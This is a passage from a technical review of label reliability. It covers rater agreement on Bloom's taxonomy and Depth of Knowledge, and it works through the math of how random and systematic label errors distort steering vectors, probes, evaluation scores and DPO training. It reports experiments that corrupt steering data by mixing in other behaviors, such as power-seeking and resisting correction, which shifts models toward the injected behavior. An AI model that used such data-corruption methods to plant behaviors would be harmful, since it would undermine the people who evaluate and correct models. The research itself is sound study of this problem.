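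Näsström's 2009 study, which Coleman also reviews, shows that raters can be inconsistent with themselves. Four assessment experts and four teachers classified 35 objectives from the Swedish mathematics curriculum, then classified them again some months later. Both groups had discussed the taxonomy and seen examples beforehand. Kappa among the experts was 0.47 the first time and 0.41 the second, while among the teachers it was 0.15 and 0.24. The experts matched their own earlier labels on 51% of the objectives on average, and the teachers on only 25%. Fixed disagreements about what the levels mean cannot explain this, because a teacher with a settled interpretation would repeat it. Coleman suggests that the teachers may have agreed less because they spread their labels over more levels and less often assigned several levels to one objective.

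### Why raters disagree

Semsar and Casagrand (2017), in *Bloom's dichotomous key*, studied the reasoning behind such disagreements. Three raters who knew a university neurophysiology course classified 26 of its questions, using a modified version of the Blooming Biology Tool, the codebook behind the osmosis examples above. All three agreed on only five questions. Each rater was then asked to go through the questions again while thinking aloud.

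Raters disagreed partly because they did not always consider what students had already been taught. For example, one question asked students to draw a nerve cell's electrical signal before and after a drug blocks its potassium channels. Semsar and Casagrand would classify this as Remember if the lecturer had shown the two graphs, Understand if the lecturer had only explained the drug's effects in detail, and Create if the lecturer had taught just the basics of the signal. Better descriptions of the levels won't help a rater who doesn't know what the lecturer taught.

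Raters also confused complexity with difficulty. One moved a question up to Apply because students "struggle with this", although Semsar and Casagrand thought it only required understanding. Dempster and Kirby describe a complex task that most students find easy, an exam essay on whether South Africa's natural environment will survive population growth. Students have to use high-level processes: analyzing several sources, judging which ones support their position and building an argument. Most do well because they have practiced this kind of essay.

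Raters also disagreed because many questions involve more than one kind of thinking. A student who calculates the net force on an ion also has to understand the forces involved, and some raters chose Understand even though the codebook required the highest level that applied. Others classified questions by single words, such as "best" or "predict", or assumed that any question with a graph required analysis.

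Missing context is part of the problem, but knowing the course did not reliably improve agreement in *Developing a Classification Tool Based on Bloom's Taxonomy* (Van Hoeij, Haarhuis and colleagues, 2004). The study compared people who had taught the course with outsiders, using short essay questions from two veterinary courses in Utrecht. According to Coleman's summary, pairs of teachers agreed on 34–57% of the questions from the first course, while pairs of outsiders agreed on 50–71%. For the second course, the ranges were 61–77% for teachers and 66–67% for outsiders. Teachers may remember different things about what they covered, whereas outsiders have only the question to go on. The two groups' labels were not interchangeable either, since the most common label in each group matched on only 65% of questions in one course and 73% in the other.

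### Agreement inside and outside a team

The gap between a team and people outside it can be much larger. In *What faculty write versus what students see*, Monrad, Bibler Zaidi and colleagues (2021) asked students, faculty and education assessment experts to classify 90 multiple-choice questions as lower-order (recall) or higher-order (apply or analyze).

| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
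| Students | 0.37 |
| Faculty | 0.37 |
| Assessment team | 0.90 |
| All three groups | 0.34 |

The assessment team's result shows that people can apply this two-way split very consistently, but reporting only that figure would mislead readers about how well other people could reproduce the labels. The alpha of 0.34 is not an exact measure of how far the team's labels differed from those of students and faculty, because it also includes disagreement within each of those groups.

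In a second phase, faculty wrote 25 questions intended as either lower-order or higher-order, and ten students classified them. The students matched the intended class 63% of the time, and the average kappa between a student and a faculty member was 0.26. Differences in subject knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. In *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, students who answered a question wrongly or without confidence were more likely to see it as higher-order. The groups also have no accepted definition to use. Xiromeriti and Newton (2024) note in *Solving Not Answering* that higher-order learning in general lacks one.

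The Blooming Biology Tool has a longer record, because both its creators and other people have used it. The creators, three biology lecturers, practiced intensively and then rated 500 questions independently. Dempster and Kirby report that at least two of the three agreed on more than 90% of them. This standard is easy to meet. Semsar and Casagrand's three raters met it on 88% of their 26 questions, even though all three agreed on only 19% and pairs agreed on an average of about 42%. The tool's creators later rated 585 questions from biology exams, including the US medical school admission test, and their kappa was 0.53, which is only moderate agreement on a stricter measure.

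Dempster and Kirby doubt that the tool is equally reliable when people other than its creators use it. Semsar and Casagrand's results support this doubt, though the comparison is imperfect because they had modified the tool and one of their raters had never used Bloom's taxonomy. Some evidence also suggests that other people can be trained to use the tool consistently. After its creators trained 36 students, more than 80% of the students agreed on the level of 31 out of 51 questions. However, these questions came from the students' own tests, so the students knew what the course had covered.

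*Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance*, a study of exam questions in children's medicine, found more encouraging agreement. Its three raters all agreed on 67% of the more subjective judgments, which included the Bloom level. Adding an independent fourth rater lowered this only to 62%. Because these figures combine Bloom levels with other judgments, such as clinical relevance, we can't tell from them how often the raters agreed on the Bloom level alone.

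How well a team's agreement extends to new raters probably depends on how the team reached it. Raters who discuss their disagreements develop rules for awkward cases, but new raters can follow these rules only if the team has added them to the codebook. In *Knowledge, application and how about competence*, four reviewers of dental exam questions met twice a month for four months to compare their classifications and reach a consensus. The study reports an "inter-rater reliability" of 81% without naming the statistic. By the later batches, each reviewer had heard the others explain many earlier decisions, which could raise agreement without making the written categories clearer.

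A research group that uses its own staff to label sycophancy has the same problem. It can find out how much of their agreement depends on the team by giving only the written codebook to people who did not help develop it.

### Training and decision aids

Researchers often recommend training to remedy low agreement, but Coleman found no experiment that tested its effect. The best evidence comes from teams that measured agreement while improving their codebook. *The process of developing a rubric to assess the cognitive complexity* (2020) describes three academics who rated multiple-choice questions written by medical students in rounds of 10, 15 and 100, discussing their disagreements after each round. Their ICC rose from 0.63 to 0.94 as they developed a three-level codebook.

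This is a large improvement, and the final figure comes from a reasonable number of questions. But the codebook and the raters' experience changed at the same time, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. The starting figure is also imprecise if it comes from only 10 questions. Dempster and Kirby's raters went through a similar process and still disagreed often, which suggests that discussion works better for some codebooks and kinds of question than for others.

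Semsar and Casagrand tried to make choosing a Bloom level more structured. Their Bloom's Dichotomous Key replaces descriptions of the levels with up to 16 yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a level. Raters first decide whether students could have memorized the answer. If not, they decide whether there is more than one valid solution, and later whether students have to interpret data.

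| | 26 practice questions, codebook | 26 practice questions, key | 155 exam questions, key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 19% | 38% | 41% |
| At least two agree | 88% | 88% | 81% |
| Match with Semsar and Casagrand's labels | 46% | 67% | Not measured |

The comparison on the practice questions favors the key because the raters had already seen those questions, and Semsar and Casagrand designed the key around the raters' mistakes on them. They argue that practice does not explain the improvement, since the raters received no feedback or further training in between. The result for the 155 exam questions is more convincing because agreement stayed at about the same level, although nobody rated those questions with the old codebook for comparison.

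Even with the key, the raters all agreed on only two in five questions. Semsar and Casagrand suggest that if the raters do not know a course, its instructor should answer the key's first question for them. This gives every rater the same information about what students could have memorized, which they could not get by practicing with the levels.

### Fewer levels

A simpler solution is to ask raters to make fewer distinctions. When Karpen and Welch merged the six levels into three, the faculty's accuracy rose from 46% to 81.8%. Some of this increase was automatic, because merging two levels turns every confusion between them into a correct answer. Karpen and Welch also chose the grouping by looking at the faculty's mistakes, so it probably fits those six questions better than it would fit new ones.

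*A Multidisciplinary Assessment of Faculty Accuracy and Reliability with Bloom's Taxonomy* tested merging the taxonomy's levels on 30 questions, with faculty from health sciences and other fields. Accuracy improved most when raters treated knowledge as one category, comprehension and application as a second, and the three highest levels as a third. Pairing adjacent levels also produced three categories but was less accurate. Agreement between raters was low overall, regardless of their experience or whether they taught health sciences. In Monrad and colleagues' study, faculty chose between only two categories, and their alpha was still 0.37.

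The opposite approach, adding sublevels to make each category more specific, has little support either. Chan and colleagues (2002) recommended it after using SOLO, a scheme that classifies the structure of students' answers. They believed that agreement had improved when they moved from five categories to nine. Coleman noticed that agreement in their figures had fallen, from a correlation of 0.66 with five categories to 0.60 with nine, though the two versions were used on different kinds of student work.

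### Webb's Depth of Knowledge

US states often use a different scheme, Depth of Knowledge, which Norman Webb developed in the late 1990s. Its levels are recall, skills and concepts, strategic thinking, and extended thinking. In alignment studies, panels of educators use it to check whether a test is as demanding as the curriculum it is meant to assess.

The Florida Department of Education has published every rating from one such study, in which six raters classified 50 items from a fifth-grade mathematics test. The high ICC it reports, 0.89, is for the average of all six ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.57 for a single rater. Pairs of raters chose the same level 68% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.45, about the same as in many studies of Bloom's taxonomy. All six raters agreed on 17 items, and on 30 of the other 33, their ratings fell in two neighboring levels.

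These ratings also show why it matters which levels are merged. No rater used the fourth level, which leaves two ways to reduce the other three to a yes-or-no label.

| Categories | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three original levels | 68% | 0.45 |
| Level 1 against levels 2 and 3 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Levels 1 and 2 against level 3 | 95% | 0.72 |

Most of the disagreement was over whether an item required recall or a skill. Merging the two higher levels keeps that boundary, so it slightly raises percent agreement but lowers kappa. Merging the two lower levels removes the boundary and raises both. The merged label is more consistent, but researchers can no longer use it to identify items that required only recall. The kappa of 0.72 also depends heavily on a few items, because fewer than 10% of the ratings were at level 3.

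Adapting the scheme to one kind of question has produced higher agreement, though on very small samples. *A Modified Depth of Knowledge Framework for Word Problems* (Bostic, Folger and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the levels for mathematics word problems. Four of the new version's developers agreed on nine out of ten problems. Three graduate students who had not helped develop it received 90 minutes of training and practiced together, then agreed on four out of six. After another discussion, they agreed on five out of seven.

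Bostic and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for this last round. One student differed from the other two on each of the remaining two problems, so 17 of the 21 pairs of labels (81%) matched. Ordinary kappa cannot be higher than percent agreement, so 0.89 must be either a weighted kappa or a mistake. With so few problems, the results can't show whether the outside raters really agreed less than the developers.

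Disagreement about Depth of Knowledge can affect what a panel concludes about a test. In *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments*, Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005) asked 20 university faculty and high school teachers to compare a California mathematics exam with the skills that the state's university system expected. The apparent match between the two varied with the subset of raters. *Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments* (Webb, Herman and Webb, 2006) found that tests looked less well aligned once disagreement between raters was taken into account. In *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge*, Wyse and Viger (2011) found some inconsistency between ratings by the people who write test items and ratings by committees of educators. Some of the writers struggled to explain what Depth of Knowledge meant.

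Discussion can reduce this disagreement without much changing the conclusions drawn from the ratings. In *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies*, Russell and Moncaleano (2020) had panels discuss the items they disagreed on in 12 Massachusetts tests, then let the panelists change their ratings. Agreement rose, but the conclusions about content alignment hardly changed for 11 of the tests, probably because they combine many ratings and changes to individual items can cancel out. A probe or steering vector trained on labels for individual items may be more sensitive to such changes.

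Discussion can also raise agreement without making judgments more accurate. Russell and Moncaleano describe a 2008 experiment on a related task, in which panelists estimated how well test takers would do on each item. Discussion brought the panelists' estimates closer together but no closer to the test takers' actual results. Showing the panelists data on test takers' performance did bring their estimates closer to those results.

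## What random and systematic label errors do to a learned target

The harm that disagreement does to a steering vector, a probe or an evaluation score depends largely on the kind of error behind it. Random label errors are unrelated to the item's content, as when a rater loses concentration or clicks the wrong button. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the item or the rater, such as a compliment in the reply or a verb in the exam question. Random errors weaken a steering vector but leave it pointing at the behavior, while systematic errors can make it point partly at something else.

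### Random errors shorten a steering vector

Suppose that half the texts in a dataset show a behavior, and that a rater gives the wrong label to a share ε of the texts in each half. Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the texts that really show the behavior and μ₋ the mean of the texts that don't, so the true steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋. Each labeled group now contains a share ε of texts that belong in the other one:

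mean(labeled positive) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

mean(labeled negative) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − 2ε)μ₊ − (1 − 2ε)μ₋ = (1 − 2ε)v

The vector shrinks but keeps its direction. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the means were (4, 1) and (1, 3), and v was (3, −2). If ε is 0.2, the means become (3.4, 1.4) and (1.6, 2.6), and their difference is (1.8, −1.2), which is 60% of v. At ε = 0.5, the vector becomes zero. Datasets of paired answers give the same result, because a pair with its labels swapped contributes its difference with the sign reversed.

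Researchers rarely know ε, but they can estimate it from the agreement between two raters. If both make random errors at rate ε, independently of each other, they match whenever both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is 0.5 when the labels are balanced, so

κ = [(1 − ε)² + ε² − 0.5] ÷ 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)²

A vector built from one rater's labels therefore has √κ times the length it would have with error-free labels. If the rater mislabels a share ε of the items, a perfect classifier will match the rater's labels on only 1 − ε of them.

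| Kappa between two raters | Error rate ε | Length the vector keeps | Perfect classifier's match with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 89% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 77% | 89% |
| 0.37 | 0.20 | 61% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 45% | 72% |

Random label errors shorten a steering vector but don't change its direction. When faculty sorted exam questions into lower-order and higher-order, their agreement was 0.37, which looks poor by any of the usual standards. If their errors were random, a vector built from one person's labels would still be 61% as long as one built from error-free labels.

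The exact figures hold only if the classes are balanced, the error rates are equal in both directions and the raters err independently. If only 10% of the texts show the behavior and ε is 0.2, only 31% of the texts labeled positive show it, and the vector keeps 28% of its length. If the raters share some of their mistakes, kappa rises without the labels becoming more accurate, and the table will underestimate ε. The vector keeps its direction as long as the mislabeled texts within each true class have the same average activation as the correctly labeled ones. Changing the class balance or the error rates then affects only its length.

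Researchers can easily correct for a shorter vector by increasing the strength α. At a kappa of 0.37, an α of about 1.6 makes up for the lost length. Increasing α doesn't restore lost precision, however. An average over a limited number of texts contains sampling noise, which doesn't shrink along with the vector, so it turns a short vector further from its proper direction than a long one. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many examples, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2.

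### Errors that follow a feature turn the vector

Now suppose that the rater tends to mistake compliments for sycophancy. To keep the arithmetic simple, let sycophancy add v to a reply's average activation and let a compliment add u. Whatever the rater does, the learned vector will be

(difference in the share of sycophantic replies) × v + (difference in the share of compliments) × u

where each difference is between the group labeled positive and the group labeled negative. If half the replies in each true class contain a compliment and the errors are random, compliments are equally common in both labeled groups and the second term is zero.

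In a hypothetical set of 400 replies, 100 fall into each combination of sycophantic or not and complimentary or not. The rater wrongly labels 80 of the 100 complimentary, non-sycophantic replies positive and labels the rest correctly. Of the 280 replies labeled positive, 200 are sycophantic and 180 contain a compliment. Of the 120 labeled negative, none are sycophantic and 20 contain a compliment. The learned vector is therefore (200/280 − 0)v + (180/280 − 20/120)u, or 0.71v + 0.48u.

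| | Random errors | Errors on compliments |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with the wrong label | 80 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Learned vector | 0.60v | 0.71v + 0.48u |
| Angle from v, if u and v are perpendicular and equally long | 0° | 34° |
| Kappa between two raters who err this way | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The last row assumes that the second rater also labels 80 of the 100 misleading replies positive, but chooses them independently of the first. The two raters then disagree on only 32 of the 400 replies. By the usual standards, this dataset counts as reliable and the one with random errors does not, even though only this dataset produces a vector that adds compliments.

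More data doesn't correct a systematic error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. A larger α doesn't help either, because it strengthens both parts of the vector. If the model's activations don't encode the feature, u is close to zero and the error does no more harm than a random one. That is unlikely when the feature is a compliment, or the verb in a question whose Bloom level someone assigned by keyword.

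### Experiments with corrupted steering data

Anderson and colleagues tested how errors in training data affect steering. They used three open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) and six behaviors from a collection of multiple-choice questions published by Anthropic: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. They corrupted up to 40% of each behavior's 800 training pairs in three ways, repeated each experiment three times, and measured how much steering raised the model's preference for the answer that shows the behavior.

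Random corruption, which replaced pairs with strings of random characters, hardly affected steering. The vector became shorter but barely changed direction, presumably because the nonsense text moved both averages toward the same point.

To test mislabeling, Anderson and colleagues swapped the positive and negative answers within some pairs, the kind of error in the derivation above. Steering became clearly weaker for most behaviors once they swapped more than 20% of the pairs. The vector mainly lost length, as the formula predicts. It should keep 60% of its length when 20% of the pairs are swapped, and 20% when 40% are swapped. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this kind of corruption would have almost no effect for anyone who can retune the steering strength.

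The third kind, coordinated behavior corruption, replaced pairs with data for one of the other five behaviors. If a share q of the pairs comes from a behavior whose own vector is w, the result is (1 − q)v + qw, which is turned from v toward w. The size of the turn depends on the angle between the two vectors. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.67 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). If both vectors were equally long, replacing 30% of the pairs would turn the vector by about 24° and cut its length to 55%. For coordinating with other AIs and seeking power, the similarity was 0.80, so the same replacement would turn the vector by only 11° and barely shorten it.

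The steering results fit this pattern. Data from an opposed behavior weakened the intended behavior and, in the Llama model, strengthened the injected one. In the example above, the injected behavior did not increase in the two larger models. Data from a similar behavior had smaller and less consistent effects, and sometimes improved steering toward the intended behavior, but still pushed the Llama model toward the injected one. A test that measures only the intended behavior would not detect this shift toward the injected behavior.

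With all three kinds of corruption, steering mostly still worked when 10–20% of the data was affected. This is reassuring about occasional labeling mistakes, but Anderson and colleagues had chosen behaviors that were easy to steer with clean data and could test against uncorrupted answer keys, advantages that someone with a flawed codebook lacks. Anderson and colleagues also corrupted pairs at random, so the swapped pairs had nothing else in common. None of the experiments included a rater who mislabels one recognizable type of answer, though mixing in a second behavior affects the geometry similarly.

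### Averages that resist outliers

Anderson and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary mean with robust means, which are averages designed to limit the influence of bad data. The one that worked best, published by Lee and Valiant in 2022, uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data. It then averages again, giving points outside that part less weight the further away they are.

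With up to 30% random corruption, the robust mean steered as strongly as clean data did. It also nearly restored performance after mislabeling, mostly by recovering the vector's length, but it did not do so when 40% of the pairs were wrong. For opposed behaviors, it removed most of the influence of the injected data.

The robust mean was unreliable when the two behaviors were similar. After the researchers mixed power-seeking data into the wealth-seeking dataset, the robust mean gave a vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did, because it had treated some of the correct data as outliers. Other robust estimators did worse, and most gave nearly the same vector as the ordinary mean. Using 8,068 training examples made the results less variable but did not remove the damage.

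Robust averaging is a poor defense against the errors that codebooks are most likely to produce, because it works by finding data that look unusual. A polite reply that a rater has mistaken for a sycophantic one probably looks much like the other replies labeled sycophantic.

### The accuracy ceiling

Label errors affect testing as well as training. If a rater's errors are random, a probe that detects the behavior perfectly will still appear to be wrong on every item that the rater mislabeled, so its expected accuracy against those labels is 1 − ε. This is the accuracy ceiling. For a probe that makes mistakes of its own, independently of the rater's,

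measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

At a random label error rate of ε = 0.2, a probe that is right 90% of the time will score 74%. Errors in the test labels account for 16 of the 26 missing points, and the probe's own mistakes account for the other 10.

Accuracy above the ceiling can also reveal systematic errors. Suppose two raters have a kappa of 0.37, which implies a ceiling of about 80%, but a probe matches one rater's held-out labels 90% of the time. If the test set is large enough to rule out luck, the probe must be predicting some of that rater's mistakes, which is possible only if those mistakes follow a pattern.

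Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, demonstrated both effects in a simulation, where they knew the correct label for every item. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then added errors to the labels to imitate a human rater, producing 200 versions with kappas between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the simulated rater's labels and once against the correct ones.

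When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the rater's labels, even when kappa was very low. The errors contained no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship and was marked down where the rater's test labels were wrong.

The second kind of simulated rater overused the least common label. The network learned to overuse it too, so at lower kappas it now scored better against the rater's labels than against the correct ones. The weaker the real relationship between the feature and the label, the higher kappa had to be to prevent this. When the relationship was very strong, scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, they were inflated at kappas that researchers commonly tolerate, and when it was weak, they could be inflated above 0.8.

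No single kappa threshold can therefore show that a dataset is safe to learn from. Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. One of their tests checks whether two raters' labels are related on the items where they disagree. If one rater often says "yes/no question" where the other says "rhetorical question", the test will show a relationship. Finding no relationship doesn't prove that the errors are random, because there may be too few disagreements to reveal a pattern.

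The test doesn't work for yes-or-no labels, because when two raters disagree, one rater's label always determines the other's. Researchers can instead check whether the disputed items share a feature, such as length or an opening compliment. Neither method will find a mistake that both raters make on the same items.

### Evaluation scores

Random errors affect an evaluation score in much the same way as a probe's accuracy. If a model truly shows a behavior in a share p of its outputs, raters will correctly mark (1 − ε)p of all outputs as positive and wrongly mark another ε(1 − p), so

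score = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

At ε = 0.2, a model with a true rate of 30% scores 38%, and a model with a true rate of 20% scores 32%. Both scores are too high, and the gap has shrunk from ten points to six. The models are still in the right order, but it takes more outputs to tell them apart. If ε is known, researchers can recover the true rate as (score − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε). But the correction is sensitive to errors in ε. Using 0.15 instead of 0.2 would correct the first score to 33% instead of 30%.

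The problem is worse for rare behaviors. If 100 of 10,000 outputs show the behavior, a true rate of 1%, the raters find 80 of them and wrongly mark 1,980 of the other 9,900. The measured rate is 20.6%, and only about 4% of the positive labels are correct.

Real raters probably do better than this on rare behaviors, because hardly anyone would label a weather forecast as power-seeking. Their false positives will mostly be outputs that resemble the behavior, such as a business plan for gaining market share, so the errors will be fewer but systematic.

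Systematic errors can make two models score differently on a behavior they show equally often. Suppose two models are both sycophantic in 20% of their replies, but the first adds a compliment to 10% of its other replies and the second to 50%. A rater who finds all the sycophantic replies but also marks 80% of these compliments as sycophancy will score the first model at 26% and the second at 52%. Training the second model to stop adding compliments would lower its score from 52% to 20% without changing how often it gives in to a user who is wrong.

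### Preference training with wrong labels

Labels also shape models through preference training, in which a rater compares two responses to the same prompt and the model learns to favor the chosen one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before training as the baseline. If a label is wrong, DPO pushes the model toward the worse response in that pair.

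Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyzed the effect of randomly flipping a share ε of these labels. If the model's activations for the two classes are tightly grouped and far apart, its error on new examples can stay close to zero until ε nears 0.5, given enough data. When the classes are less well separated, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)², the same factor that the sampling argument for steering vectors gives.

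The researchers tested this on two behaviors from the Anthropic collection. For "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between agents that cannot communicate), the activations of Llama 3.1 8B were well separated, and accuracy held up as more labels were flipped. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the separation was less than a third as large and accuracy began to fall sooner. A smaller model separated both behaviors less clearly and was less robust to flipped labels. The same error rate can therefore be harmless for one behavior and harmful for another, and you can't tell which from kappa or the labels alone.

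If ε is known, it is possible to remove the bias from random flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version called robust DPO, which replaces the usual loss (the quantity that training reduces) with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this formula equals the loss on the correct labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε reverses the shrinkage that the flips cause, as a larger α does for a steering vector. It also magnifies the noise, and the formula is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

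Errors may also be more common in one direction, for example if raters tend to choose whichever response comes first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for preference pairs, this case reduces to one with equal error rates, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and can be switched. Errors that depend on the content of the responses are harder to handle. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows each preference pair to have its own two error rates, which covers a rater who prefers flattery. But nobody can observe those rates, so a training method has to infer them.

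*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model being trained to infer which labels are wrong. It compares how strongly the model and its frozen copy favor the labeled response over the other one. If the model favors the labeled response clearly more than the copy does, the method treats the label as correct. If the model favors it clearly less, the method treats the label as flipped and trains partly in the opposite direction. If there is little difference, the method discourages a strong preference either way.

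To test this, they flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels and compared the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The table shows how often a model rater preferred the answers of the models trained on flipped labels, so 50% means the rater favored neither side.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |
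| ROPO | 56% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| RE-PO | 47% | 48% | 41% | 39% |
| Dr.DPO | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| γ-PO | 52% | 49% | 44% | 31% |
| rDPO | 49% | 47% | 35% | 27% |

Every method in the table is meant to improve on ordinary DPO, but four of the six did much worse than it once 30% of the labels were wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one small model and 80 questions. Two of the methods apparently did best with 20% of the labels flipped, which is more likely luck than a benefit of wrong labels.

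The method also identifies wrong labels imperfectly. With 20% of the labels flipped, it ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A deeper weakness, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge, is that the comparison can mislead when the model and its frozen copy share a systematic error. If the model already favors flattering answers, a label that rewards flattery will look correct, and an accurate label that penalizes it may look flipped.

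### Weighting raters by reliability

When several people label each pair, their disagreements provide evidence about who makes mistakes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to choose the labels and to set how strongly the model learns from each one.

The method assumes that every pair has a true answer: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Each rater has a table showing how likely they are to give each label for each true answer. The method starts with a guess at these tables and uses them to calculate how likely each answer is for every pair. It then updates the tables and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability score is their probability of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible answers.

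The most probable answer becomes the training label, and the method discards the pairs it considers tied. It then weights the rest by how far the raters agree. If P is the share of the votes for one response, counting reliable raters more and leaving out votes for a tie, agreement is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The agreement score s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The training weight is ½[tanh(s ÷ λ) + 1], where λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable raters, a pair with a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, and a pair with a 3–2 vote has a weight of 0.51, which is still more than half as much.

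Huang and colleagues added reliability weighting to three preference-training methods and tested it with two models, two datasets and three measures of quality. It improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, and the other four fell by about one point or less. For ordinary DPO with Llama 3 8B on the MultiPref dataset, the win rate on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains were for SimPO, another of the three methods. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, SimPO without the weighting lowered Llama's win rate on a general benchmark from 31.6% to 12.3%. With the weighting, the win rate was 25.6%, still lower than before training on those labels.

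Much of the benefit seems to come from changing or removing labels, not from the weights. In the MultiPref experiment with DPO, the win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 37.5% with the new labels alone, 35.8% with the weights alone, and 38.3% with both. The method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every rater's vote counted equally. Simply removing the pairs on which the raters were least confident achieved part of the gain on two of the three measures, though removing pairs at random would presumably not have helped.

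The reliability scores need careful interpretation. Most of the very low scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had labeled only a few pairs, so those scores may reflect a lack of data. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues had to treat everyone who gave the third rating of a pair, for example, as the same person. The method also measures each rater's reliability by comparison with the other raters. If most of them prefer flattery, they will get high scores and a rater who objects will get a low one.

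### When steering fails for other reasons

Steering often fails for reasons that may have nothing to do with labels. Braun and colleagues built vectors for 36 behaviors with Llama 2 7B and found that steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. Better labels would not fix this if the main problem is that the model doesn't represent some behaviors as a single direction.

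They found that steering worked better and more consistently for behaviors whose training data scored high on either of two properties. The first is directional agreement, which is how closely the difference within each pair of answers lines up with the average difference. The second is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, explains the first result by cancellation. The differences within individual pairs had broadly similar lengths for all the behaviors, but when they pointed in different directions they partly canceled out, leaving a short average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviors that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

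Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none was consistently better. With each, steering moved between 29% and 43% of the answers the wrong way. Braun concludes that the cause is probably the way the model represents the behavior, and that better training data can't solve it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It presents a method that follows a curved path through the activations instead of a straight line, and reports that the method is most effective where the activations are strongly curved.

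These findings show that clean labels are not enough, but label errors may still contribute. A pair with its labels swapped points the opposite way, so random mislabeling lowers directional agreement and shortens the average vector, as Braun describes. All seven prompt types used the same answer keys, so a dataset with many wrong keys would have done badly with every prompt type. Each wrong key in the test set would also have made successful steering look like a failure. Braun notes that the results are correlational and come from a single model.

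Label errors alone are still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Random errors would have to affect about 25% of the pairs in the hardest datasets and none in the easiest to double the ratio of the typical difference to the steering vector, as in the comparison above. The questions come from the collection that Im and Li chose for its relatively clean labels, and Anderson and colleagues found that behaviors with a clear direction could tolerate 10–20% corruption.

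The two problems can also compound each other. Im and Li's results suggest that each label error does more harm when a behavior is poorly separated, so the hardest behaviors to steer may also be those that most need accurate labels. To investigate why steering fails, researchers can ask new raters to relabel a sample of the training pairs without seeing the answer key. If many of the new labels contradict the key, label errors could be the cause. If nearly all of them match and steering still fails, the model's representation is the more likely cause, unless the raters and the key share a mistake.

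## Whether a label measures the behavior it names

Raters who share a mistake can agree closely, so to find the mistake, researchers need evidence about what the labels measure. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well such evidence supports reading a label or score as a measure of the construct it names.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain the idea with a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Calling the test a measure of proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because the scores might reflect academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl would check whether the scores correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with other anxiety tests. They would also check that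 the scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, since a strong correlation would be expected if the test measured ambition.

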